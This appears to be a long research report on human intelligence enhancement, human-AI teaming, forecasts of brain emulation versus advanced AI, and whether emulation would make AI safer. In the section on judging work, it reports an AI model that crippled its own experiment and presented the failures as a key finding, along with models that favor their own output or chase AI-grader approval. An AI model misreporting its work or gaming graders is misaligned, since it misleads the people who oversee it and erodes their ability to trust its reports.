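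*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. Mollick thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition but falls well behind people in some areas. The technology can settle a 90-year-old problem in mathematics but can't reliably design a chart, so "jagged" is a fair description.

The skilled professionals who outperform AI at Epoch don't have IQs of 175, so people don't need to be enhanced to have what the models lack. Enhanced people would have an advantage over AI here only if raising intelligence also improves this kind of judgement, or if it lets people do things that neither professionals nor AI can do now.

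### What higher human ability buys

On a bell curve, each extra SD is much rarer than the last.

| SDs above average | IQ | Rarity | Expected number among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 145 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 5 | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 7 | 205 | 1 in 780 billion | 0.01 |

Seven SD is so rare that probably nobody has ever reached it. The two lower rows of the table are extrapolations, because test makers can't find people at those levels to calibrate a test on. The figures also describe only rank, not how much more research a person at 7 SD could do than one at 5 SD.

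The best evidence on the outcomes of very high ability comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed gifted American children since the 1970s. *Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) reported on 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning before age 13, about 3.7 SD above average. By 38, many held senior positions in business, law, medicine, universities and technology. Lubinski and colleagues had earlier found, according to *Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test*, that children identified in such talent searches earned PhDs at 50 times the general rate.

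More ability seems to keep helping even at these levels. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reviewed the research and found little support for some psychologists' suggestion that extra intelligence stops making people more creative beyond a certain point. Studies that seemed to find such a threshold were often small, and the level at which they found it varied. Within groups of exceptionally talented people, higher scores still predicted more creative achievement.

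Ability is only weakly linked to creative achievement in science across the whole population, with Wai and Brown citing a correlation of 0.19. If that correlation held at the highest levels of ability, a person 7 SD above average in ability would be only 1.3 SD above average in scientific achievement, or in about the top tenth.

Even a weak correlation can greatly change the odds of rare success. Suppose that ability and scientific achievement both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.19. Someone of average ability would have about a 1 in 1,200 chance of being among the top thousandth of scientific achievers. Someone at 7 SD would have about a 1 in 27 chance, which is 44 times higher but still low. On these assumptions, a plan that depended on enhanced scientists would need about 27 people at 7 SD for each one who reached that level of achievement.

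The true link between ability and achievement may be stronger than this correlation, because most of the studies behind it relied on self-reported achievements and left out gifted samples. But the studies of gifted children cannot separate the effect of ability from everything that came with it, such as educated parents, special programmes and a strong interest in the subject. A child whose parents chose an embryo for its polygenic score might get the ability without the interest.

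### A single gain and a rising score

A genetic enhancement happens once. The person keeps learning, but the next genetic improvement comes only with another generation, about 20 years later. AI scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. The first children chosen by predicted intelligence at the end of 2026 will turn 15 in 2042, and by then AI developers will have had 13 more periods of that length.

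These numbers measure different things, so a gain of 92 percentage points on a test can't be converted into SDs of human ability. Once a model has solved nearly every problem, the test also can't show how much better the next model is. AI progress may also slow. Still, the children would enter a world with the AI of the 2040s, and the weaknesses that Hong and colleagues found in 2026 are poor evidence of what those systems will be unable to do. Adult enhancement would face the same difficulty to a lesser degree, because each round of experiments takes two to four years.

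Scores for realistic work are rising quickly too. The best average score at Epoch rose from 65% in October to 82% in November. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try and Epoch now partly automates it. They expect to drop the other tasks as models become equally reliable at them.

### People working with AI

If software tools count as enhancement, AI is the only strong candidate already in wide use. The human-computer chess teams that Vinge had hoped for beat the best programs playing alone for some years. Then the programs improved until a human partner added almost nothing.

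Experiments on other tasks show a similar pattern. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two working together. On average, the pair scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone. Pairs tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better, probably because people could not tell when to overrule it. Pairs lost most on decisions, such as spotting faked content, and did better when creating something.

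A trial by Goh and colleagues the same year shows how this happens with experts. Fifty American doctors worked through difficult diagnostic cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by those without it, even though GPT-4 on its own scored about 90%.

In a 2023 study of 758 management consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some and not to others. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 worked 25% faster than those without it, and graders rated their work much more highly. On a problem designed to mislead the model, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

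AI tools slowed experienced programmers down in an early test but now probably speed them up. In 2025 the evaluation group METR found that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. When METR repeated the experiment in early 2026, programmers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. Some left out tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the true benefit was probably larger.

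Few controlled trials cover the strongest models of late 2026, which are only weeks or months old, so the evidence about them comes mostly from individual cases. At Epoch, a person still improves the AI's work by finding and fixing its mistakes. In mathematics, OpenAI's staff chose which problem the agents should focus on and passed ideas between the groups, so people who know which questions to pursue can probably still add a great deal. On a well-defined task that a model usually gets right, such as a diagnosis from a written case or a simple chart, a person may add nothing or make the result worse.

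### Doing the work and judging it

People can often judge work that they could not have done. Finding the two primes that multiply to a given 300-digit number may be impossible in practice, but anyone with a computer can check the answer by multiplying them. Lean similarly lets a computer check proofs, so readers of OpenAI's result don't have to follow the agents' reasoning. They only need to confirm that the formal statement describes the right problem.

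Most research has no such check. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limits so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The summary would have misled a supervisor who read nothing else. An argument that an AI system is safe is much more like this experiment than like a Lean proof, so overseeing AI depends heavily on people or systems that can recognise bad work.

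AI is not yet a reliable substitute for human judges. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that more capable models are no less biased towards their own work and can be more so. Hong saw this bias at Epoch, where models preferred their own output to better work by people. Mowshowitz warns in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If AI systems both do the research and grade it, they could drift far from what people intended without any of them reporting a problem.

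Good judgment is a better argument for enhanced people than the hope that they would out-produce AI. A few hundred brilliant scientists could matter a lot if they decided which results to trust and what thousands of AI agents should do next, even though they would add very little to the amount of research AI can do.

AI systems can produce too much text for even the best judge to read. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages, and someone who spent ten seconds on each would need nearly four working years to read them all. An enhanced person would have to rely on samples and AI-written summaries, though greater intelligence might help them choose better samples and notice when a summary doesn't make sense.

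It is also unclear how much better enhanced people's judgement would be. The studies of gifted children count degrees, patents and publications, but don't show whether people with higher scores are better at finding the flaw in someone else's argument. The doctors in Goh's trial were highly trained, yet they often failed to recognise a better diagnosis than their own. Researchers could test now whether higher ability improves judgement, by giving AI-written research with known errors to people whose abilities range from average to the top 1 in 10,000 and counting the errors each group finds.

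## Forecasts of which comes first

Most forecasts put the first human brain emulation between the late 2040s and the end of the century. Many AI forecasters now expect AI to outperform top human experts by about 2030. On fairly typical assumptions, emulation has about a 7% chance of arriving first, which would require AI to progress much more slowly than those forecasters expect.

### Dates for a human emulation

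The most famous forecast of brain emulation has failed. In July 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, told a TED conference that scientists could build a human brain in a computer within ten years. In 2013 the European Union backed his Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed a protest letter the next year, and the project soon changed its leadership. In 2015 Markram's group published a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, less than a two-millionth of the number in a human brain. The European project ended in 2023 without emulating a human brain.

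Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, tried to replace such promises with a range of dates. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumed that emulation needs affordable computing power, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. It arrives when the last of these is ready:

T(emulation) = max(T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience))

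He drew each date at random from a range he thought reasonable and repeated this 100,000 times. The computing budget varied from $1 million to $1 billion, and the level of detail centred on the electrical behaviour of individual cells. He assumed that serious work on scanning would start within 30 years of 2014 and take ten years, give or take ten. The neuroscience had a much wider spread. A quarter of the successful scenarios produced an emulation before 2053, half before 2064 and three-quarters before 2080. Only 2.4% did so before 2040. In a fifth of all scenarios, computers stopped improving before they could run an emulation.

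The median depends heavily on how computing prices change. With an older set of price data it was 2059, but about half the scenarios failed. Robin Hanson objected in *Computing cost floor soon* that Sandberg's curve made prices reach a permanent minimum too early. Sandberg also tried a curve with no minimum, and the median moved later, to 2115, because it followed the slow long-run trend and missed the faster progress after 2000.

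Sandberg also assumed that computers would have enough memory long before they had enough processing speed. Binder more recently calculated the reverse, and estimated that renting enough chips would cost about $350 million a year. A project at the top of Sandberg's budget range could already afford that. If Binder's simulated neurons are detailed enough, the main obstacles are now scanning and neuroscience, the parts of Sandberg's model that rest most on guesswork. Sandberg admits that his results are largely a combination of his own guesses, and warns that a neuroscience breakthrough could come suddenly after years of apparent stagnation.

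Other forecasts from that period are vaguer. In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2013), Eth and colleagues reviewed the technologies for scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, running the model, and giving it a body and surroundings. They thought emulation would probably arrive by 2063, but were very unsure whether anyone would develop tiny probes that could record neurons throughout a living brain. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expected emulations within roughly a century, a range wide enough to be consistent with nearly all the other forecasts.

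Schons gives the most detailed recent dates. He expects an accurate emulation of a fly or larval fish in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which extends the human range to the late 2090s. His human forecast is for a generic brain, not an upload of a specific person.

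His human date requires costs to fall faster than they have. At $30 billion, a map of 86 billion neurons would have to cost about 35 cents per neuron, before any spending on the model. If the cost started at $100 per neuron in 2024 and halved every 5.2 years, it would reach that level in about 2066. To get there by 2047, it would have to halve every 2.8 years. New tracing software makes that pace believable for a while, but a date in the 2060s depends on fewer favorable developments.

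The Allen Institute wrote in May 2026 that human brain emulation was probably a few decades away. This only weakly supports Schons's date because Anton Arkhipov, a scientist at the institute, worked with Schons on the 2025 report.

David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, is more optimistic. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 discussion between him, Sandberg and others, quotes his view that his plan might achieve "human uploads before 2040, maybe even faster, given unlimited funding". But emulation research receives perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and fewer than 500 people work on it worldwide.

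| Forecaster | Year | What would arrive | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markram | 2009 | A detailed model of a human brain | Research plan | 2019 |
| Eth and colleagues | 2013 | A human mind with its memories and skills | Review of technologies | Probably by 2063 |
| Sandberg | 2014 | A one-to-one model of a human brain | Random scenarios | Median 2064, if feasible |
| Hanson | 2016 | Emulated workers | Broad judgement | Within about a century |
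| Dalrymple | 2023 | Uploads of people | Engineering plan with unlimited funding | Possibly before 2040 |
| Schons | 2026 | A generic human brain | Cost trends and expert interviews | Late 2040s to late 2090s |
| Allen Institute | 2026 | A human brain emulation | Summary of researchers' views | A few decades away |

### Dates for advanced AI

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives forecasts for two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. All the forecasters think the first will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of the second arriving before 2028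 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume no large, deliberate slowdown in AI development.

Their main evidence is an assessment by METR, the evaluation group, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, and extrapolate in several ways:

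- A straight line through the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing worthwhile experiments, reaches the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027.
- Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI can do point to late 2027.
- Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work, if they keep growing exponentially, point to mid-2028.
- The group's full model, limited to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs must also match slower progress in May 2026.

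The methods rely on much of the same recent evidence from one company, so the agreement between these dates supports them less than agreement between independent methods would.

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings before changing his mind. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that some of the acceleration probably came from giving researchers more computing power for experiments. He also doubts the staff estimates, which reached 12-fold in October. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI asked what they would give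 up to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2, not instead of no AI.

Tadepalli has a stronger objection to the step from automating AI research to excelling at everything else. A model that automates AI research can still lack the data it needs to excel at other work, and METR's report does not address this. His argument weakens the case for expert-dominating AI in 2027 more than the case for a superhuman AI researcher.

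Several other forecasters fall between these positions. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

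In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan agree that AI will keep improving quickly and may automate AI research, but they do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They expect people and organisations to adapt slowly, so AI's effects on society would lag behind its abilities. They do not offer a date of their own, but if they are right, people may still be in charge when brain emulation arrives, even if AI by then passes every test of expert ability.

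Benson-Tilsen disagrees about AI itself. In the *FAQ* he rejects any forecast that gives AGI more than an 80% chance within 15 years, because he has seen no convincing case that researchers have found all the ideas AGI needs. He expects AI to speed up coding much more than the conceptual research he thinks matters most. He does not expect emulation soon either, and thinks it would take longer than genetic enhancement.

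| Forecaster | Milestone | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Extrapolation and a model of AI progress | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Better than top experts at nearly everything | The same | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | Group forecast | About 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Personal judgement | Just under 50% in 2027 |
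| Hassabis | AGI | Personal judgement | 2028–2029 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | Personal judgement | By 2030 |
| Benson-Tilsen | AGI able to improve itself and take over | Argument about missing ideas | At most 80% by 2041 |

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. Specialists did better but were still too cautious. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Twenty-one months later, OpenAI published its agents' computer-checked solution to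 one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Forecasts have been more accurate on narrower questions. In a survey of mostly junior AI professionals, the median forecasts of AI performance in 2025 on tests related to AI research were largely correct, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Half of those respondents expected human-level AI by 2030, and 90% by 2040.

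The AI Futures Project was among the few groups to err in the other direction, by predicting progress that was too fast, but its forecast was still much closer than most. Its *AI 2027* scenario, from April 2025, described AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029.

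The group's dates also move a lot. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2025 and 2028 a month later. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by early 2026 he did not expect even the Automated Coder, a lower bar than AGI, until late 2029, and in April he moved that date to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little further change. Their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR estimated less than three months later. Such a surprise is a good reason to revise the model, but also a reason to suspect that METR's estimate is too high.

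Too few forecasts of human emulation have been tested to measure their accuracy in the same way. Markram's was badly wrong, and worm emulation has taken longer than experts predicted, but Sandberg gave early success almost no chance and has been right so far. AI forecasters also have a long history of excessive optimism, so their recent underestimates may not continue. Still, correcting the forecasts in both fields for their recent errors would move AI earlier and emulation later.

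### The chance that emulation comes first

The probability that emulation comes first depends on how uncertain each arrival date is, especially on how late AI might be, so it cannot be estimated from two single dates such as 2028 for AI and 2064 for emulation.

Suppose AI that outperforms top experts has an 80% chance of arriving before 2032. If it doesn't, it is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2032 to 2082. Emulation is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2040 to 2090. It can then come first only if both dates fall between 2040 and 2082, a window of 42 years. If AI has missed 2032, the chance of that is (42/50)², or 71%. Emulation comes first in half of those cases, so:

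P(emulation first) = (1 − 0.80) × ½ × (42/50)² ≈ 0.07

The table varies both assumptions. Its second row uses an approximation of Sandberg's distribution instead of the even spread. The third spreads emulation over the 50 years after 2048, which roughly fits the delays Schons allows for.

| Emulation dates | AI 50% likely before 2032 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040–2090 | 18% | 7% | 4% | 2% |
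| Sandberg's distribution | 18% | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| 2048–2098 | 12% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 2060–2110 | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

Sandberg's detailed simulation and a flat guess give almost the same answer, so further work on the shape of the emulation forecast would add little. Halving the chance that AI does not arrive by 2032 halves every result. All the figures assume that emulation is possible. If there is a one-in-five chance that it never works, the 7% estimate falls to less than 6%.

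The chance of AGI arriving after 2032 also affects which comes first. The *FAQ* illustrates this with constant hazard rates, meaning that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it has not already arrived. At 5% a year from the start of 2027, AGI would have a 23% chance of arriving before 2032, and emulation would come first 18% of the time with the 2040–2090 dates. At 10% a year, AGI would have a 41% chance of arriving before 2032, half of what the main example assumes. But emulation would come first only 5% of the time, because AGI would rarely take until the second half of the century to arrive. Someone who doubts the 2027 forecasts can therefore still think emulation is very unlikely to come first.

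Genetic enhancement has similar odds of coming first in the main example. If the first children from strong embryo selection turn 15 in 2061, there is about an 8% chance that AI will not yet outperform top experts by then.

### Why the dates are linked

The calculation treats the dates as independent, although the same events could affect both. A war or a chip shortage could delay AI and make an emulation harder to build or run. If whatever delays AI also delays emulation by ten years, emulation's chance of coming first drops from 7% to 4%. AI could also be late while existing AI models keep getting better at tracing neurons and fitting brain models. If this brings emulation forward by five years, its chance of coming first rises from 7% to 9%.

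Funding also links emulation to AI. Binder thinks that spending as much on emulation research as on AI, hundreds of billions of dollars, would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but he does not expect it before AGI. A collapse in AI investment might free talented engineers for neuroscience, or it might reduce funding for both fields. A pause that restricts only AI would help emulation most, since microscopy and laboratory work could continue.

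The strongest link between the AI and emulation timelines is that advanced AI would speed up neuroscience. This could bring emulation forward by decades, but it would not make emulation more likely to come first, because advanced AI would already exist. It would also make Sandberg's and Schons's emulation dates far too late in the futures that AI forecasters consider most likely.

### From AGI to a human emulation

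In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, Binder estimates how long emulation would take after AGI, assuming that AI soon becomes superintelligent. Correcting errors in traced neurons would become almost free, and AI could design better experiments, but technicians or robots would have to preserve, cut, swell, stain and photograph a real brain. He estimates that this would take six months at best, with about $10 billion of equipment and no failures. More realistically, he expects it to take over a year.

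Several steps have to happen in order before a human brain is scanned. Researchers first need to work out the brain's learning rules, and the laboratory-grown neurons used to study them take one to three months to mature. They then need to emulate at least one mouse, and probably many. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that had failed to label an important protein could not go back and look for it. Binder considers two months per round of mouse tests optimistic.

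The table adds up these steps. The slower column assumes three rounds of mouse tests and a one-year scan.

| Step | Fast | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Growing neurons to test the learning rules | 1 month | 3 months |
| Testing the whole method on mice | 2 months | 6 months |
| Scanning a human brain | 3 months | 12 months |
| Total | 6 months | 21 months |

A three-month scan would need about 64,000 microscopes of a kind that nobody yet makes at the required resolution. At current prices for similar instruments, they would cost $11 billion to $16 billion. Manufacturers now make a few hundred similar research microscopes a year, so factories would have to expand enormously while the mouse tests were under way. The laboratory would process the brain as 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre each. Each block takes four or five days, most of it spent waiting for gels to set and chemicals to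 soak in. More machines would let a laboratory process more blocks at once but would not shorten these waits.

Neither total includes testing the finished emulation. Testers would need to check whether it stays sane and keeps learning normally over long periods. At five times human speed, a year of its experience would take more than ten weeks. A serious fault would mean changing the model and starting the test again.

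Schons doubts that AI would shorten the work this much. He expects enormous gains at some stages but does not think they will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another. The work also relies on skills that people learn over years in the laboratory, expensive equipment, and human brain tissue, which raises ethical questions. His concern resembles a rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If a share s of a project cannot go any faster and AI speeds up the rest k-fold, then:

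new time = old time × (s + (1 − s)/k)

Schons's date for a human emulation is roughly 22 years away. If 30% of that time is physical work that AI cannot shorten, and AI does the rest ten times faster, the project takes about eight years. Even if AI did the rest instantly, it would take 6.6 years. Finishing in one year would require AI to eliminate more than 95% of the total time.

That is possible if most of the 22 years would be spent raising money, training people and trying methods that fail. Much of it probably would be, since the physical steps in Binder's schedule take only months when they work. Schons was also writing about AI's help in general, whereas Binder assumes superintelligence. But Binder's fast schedule leaves almost no room for surprises, which are likely because no one has yet emulated even a worm.

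In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple ranks the project's tasks by how soon AI could take them over. Software that traces neurons comes first, followed by modelling their activity, making microscopes collect data more efficiently, and designing new instruments. Planning the manufacture of the microscopes and keeping them repaired come last in his ranking, because AI that could do this would be close to running a fleet of robots without people. Another participant is more worried about an emulation that fails for no obvious reason. AI could quickly check the scan, the software and the biological data for errors, but it might be much harder to discover that everyone had left out an important part of the brain.

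Dalrymple thought there was about a 70% chance that the many kinds of protein in neurons' membranes would be a serious obstacle, because labels can distinguish too few of them. Researchers could instead scan with powerful X-rays from a particle accelerator, which by one estimate could cover a whole human brain in about a year. X-rays distinguish even fewer proteins, so this would help only if the size and shape of a synapse reveal most of what it does. He suggested testing such questions on small clumps of human brain cells grown in a dish, since researchers can film all the live cells and then scan the same clump. They could find many faults this way before anyone scanned a mouse.

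A delay of one to several years after superintelligence therefore seems more likely than six months, and it could be much longer if AI stays near the level of human experts. AI could advance a lot in even one year. Lifland and colleagues think it could pass both of their milestones within 2027, while the human scan alone takes a year in the slower schedule.

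## Whether brain emulation would make AI safer or more dangerous

Supporters of brain emulation hope to put a person with human values into a computer, where copies could think faster than the original and work on aligning AI. Critics reply that the research would help AI developers long before it produced an emulated person, that such a person might not stay trustworthy, and that emulated people would soon build AI anyway. Both sides developed many of their arguments when emulation seemed to have a real chance of arriving before advanced AI. That now looks unlikely, which weakens some arguments on both sides.

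### The case for emulating people

Anna Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority of participants expected emulation to make the arrival of AGI safer. Salamon developed its argument with Carl Shulman at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI* describes a May 2024 meeting of 60 experts in Berkeley on whether emulation and brain technology could guide alignment.

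In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon argues that an AI could have almost any goals, and that a very capable AI would kill everyone in pursuing most of them. An emulation would instead start with the goals of the person it copied. Those goals might not be admirable, but people know a lot about human motives and could prepare before the technology existed by deciding whom to copy and designing institutions that give the copies good reasons to cooperate.

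Copying would also allow tests that nobody can run on a living person. Researchers could save an emulation, put it in a difficult situation and watch what it does. They could then restart the saved copy, which would not remember the test, and try a different situation. They could give each copy a narrow role in which they had already seen the emulation behave well.

Salamon expected the speed of emulated researchers to give them more time for safety work. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb. A country with the same lead in emulation, whose emulated researchers thought 1,000 times faster than people, would have 4,000 years of thinking time before anyone caught up. If emulations can run at only about five times human speed, as Binder calculates, the same lead gives 20 years, which would be useful but much less likely to be enough.

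Faster minds would also make computers seem slower, which Salamon argues would favour careful theory over trial and error and make it easier to watch what an AI was doing. While an AI experiment ran for a day, a researcher at 1,000 times human speed would have nearly three years to think about it, but one at five times human speed would have only five days.

David Dalrymple's plan to upload people before 2040 rests on a similar hope. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* presents the plan as an alternative to slowing AI down or making alignment researchers more productive, because it would run the researchers faster. The host compares it to OpenAI's earlier plan to build an automated alignment researcher, except that this researcher would begin as a human.

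A broader version of the case concerns "digital people", a term that the writer and grantmaker Holden Karnofsky popularised in 2021. Its supporters expect emulated people to be cheap and numerous enough to check every important decision an AI made and to fill jobs that companies might otherwise give to AI, which would reduce the incentive to develop AI. Both claims fail at Binder's prices, because an hour of an emulated person's thought would cost $8,000 to $40,000.

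A more plausible claim may be that emulated people would have a strong interest in strict supervision of large data centres, because anyone who stole a copy of a person could enslave it. The same supervision could restrict dangerous AI.

The most ambitious proposal is to improve an emulation step by step until it becomes superintelligent. Researchers would make a small change to the simulated brain, test the result, and keep the change only if the person still seemed sane and kind. If this worked, the superintelligence would have begun as a trusted human. A reviewer of Byrnes's *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) suggested a more modest use, letting an AI study an emulation to learn what people value. This could work even if the emulation ran very slowly.

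### How emulation research could speed up AI

Benson-Tilsen, the advocate of genetic enhancement, argues in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) that trying to build a complete emulation would do more harm than good. He agrees, however, that the emulation itself would be extremely valuable and probably worth its risks.

He starts from the premise that partial emulations will come before whole ones. He uses "partial emulation" for anything that captures some of what makes brains capable, such as an accurate model of how one neuron changes over a long period, or a method for producing such models. Some parts of the problem are much easier than others. Small brains are easier to measure than large ones, the brain's surface is easier to reach than its deeper structures, and changes over milliseconds are easier to observe than changes over weeks. Researchers will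 therefore solve the problem piece by piece, and some pieces will stay missing for a long time.

Benson-Tilsen's next premise is that AI developers will be able to use the pieces. A complete emulation would think as well as a person, so researchers close to finishing one must already know much of what makes people intelligent. AI companies have more practice than neuroscientists at turning such knowledge into working systems. Benson-Tilsen doubts that the knowledge would stay secret for long, because staff change jobs and even the news that something is possible helps competitors.

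Finally, he argues that human abilities are easier to capture than human values. A useful AI needs only some of the brain's abilities, but a trustworthy emulation needs nearly everything that makes a person humane. When researchers can't measure part of the brain, they will be tempted to train an artificial network to fill the gap. Rewarding such a network for being useful is much easier than rewarding it for working as a human brain does. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge as its artificial parts learned in ways no brain does.

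Benson-Tilsen concludes that a brain emulation project will probably stall between 5% and 95% complete, far enough along to help AI developers but not to produce a trustworthy person.

Existing models support parts of this argument. The fly models can't learn, so partial emulations have come first. The "digital sphinx", a virtual fly with a worm's connectome, shows that a trained network can mask an error as large as using the wrong animal's connectome.

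There is much less evidence that AI developers could use the pieces. They have gained little or nothing so far from models of worms and flies. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is because emulation hasn't progressed far enough to yield anything useful to them. That may be true, but if so, we can't test his claim against past experience.

He considers several ways around the problem. A single secret project could do all the work, but it would have to prevent leaks for many years. Researchers could try to copy a brain without understanding it, but they would still need to test their methods on small pieces of brain, and anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. They could leave out the slow processes behind learning, which may be the part most valuable to AI developers, but the emulation would behave like a person for perhaps a minute, and he doubts it would be much more useful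 than a language model.

### Flourish and the brain's "core algorithm"

The startup Flourish is testing whether AI developers can benefit from brain research. Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist, founded it in 2025. According to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, they are betting that neuroscientists and AI researchers working together can find the basic procedure by which the brain learns and thinks. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that a $500 million funding round valued the company at $2.5 billion and that Bezos provided about a fifth of the money.

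Flourish uses connectomics to design AI systems, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*. It plans to equip its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, small structures of neurons that many scientists consider important for processing information. The company says a server graphics chip uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information, and it hopes to cut that more than tenfold. It expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it plans to offer a model for consumer devices that keeps learning as people use it.

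The $500 million is more than ten times what emulation research receives in a year. It shows that investors will fund brain research they hope to use in AI, but not that the research is useful. Finding a learning method in the brain that beat the ones AI companies already use would strongly support Benson-Tilsen's argument. If Flourish failed to find one in five years, that would be weaker evidence against his argument, because five years may be too short.

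An emulation project could do less harm if Flourish finds the brain's algorithm anyway, because emulation researchers will have less left to reveal. Benson-Tilsen grants that a race to build an emulation might make sense if Flourish had found the algorithm but had not yet turned it into a dangerous AI. He thinks that until then, talented people working on the same questions could still make matters worse, even if they meant well.

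### Why a wiring map may be safer

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align brain-like AI, agrees that a typical emulation project would probably do more harm than good. He makes an exception for connectomes. In his theory, the cortex and several other large regions run general learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the innate drives, such as hunger, loneliness and perhaps compassion, that determine what a person finds rewarding. Engineers who understood only the learning algorithms could build a very capable AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone. Byrnes therefore wants scientists to understand the drives before the cortex, preferably long before.

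He expects connectomes to help mostly with the drives. The wiring of an adult cortex largely records what the animal has learned, so it shows little about how the animal learned it, just as the finished parameters of an AI model don't show the program that trained it. Scientists have also already published a great deal about the cortex, so he thinks another map would add little.

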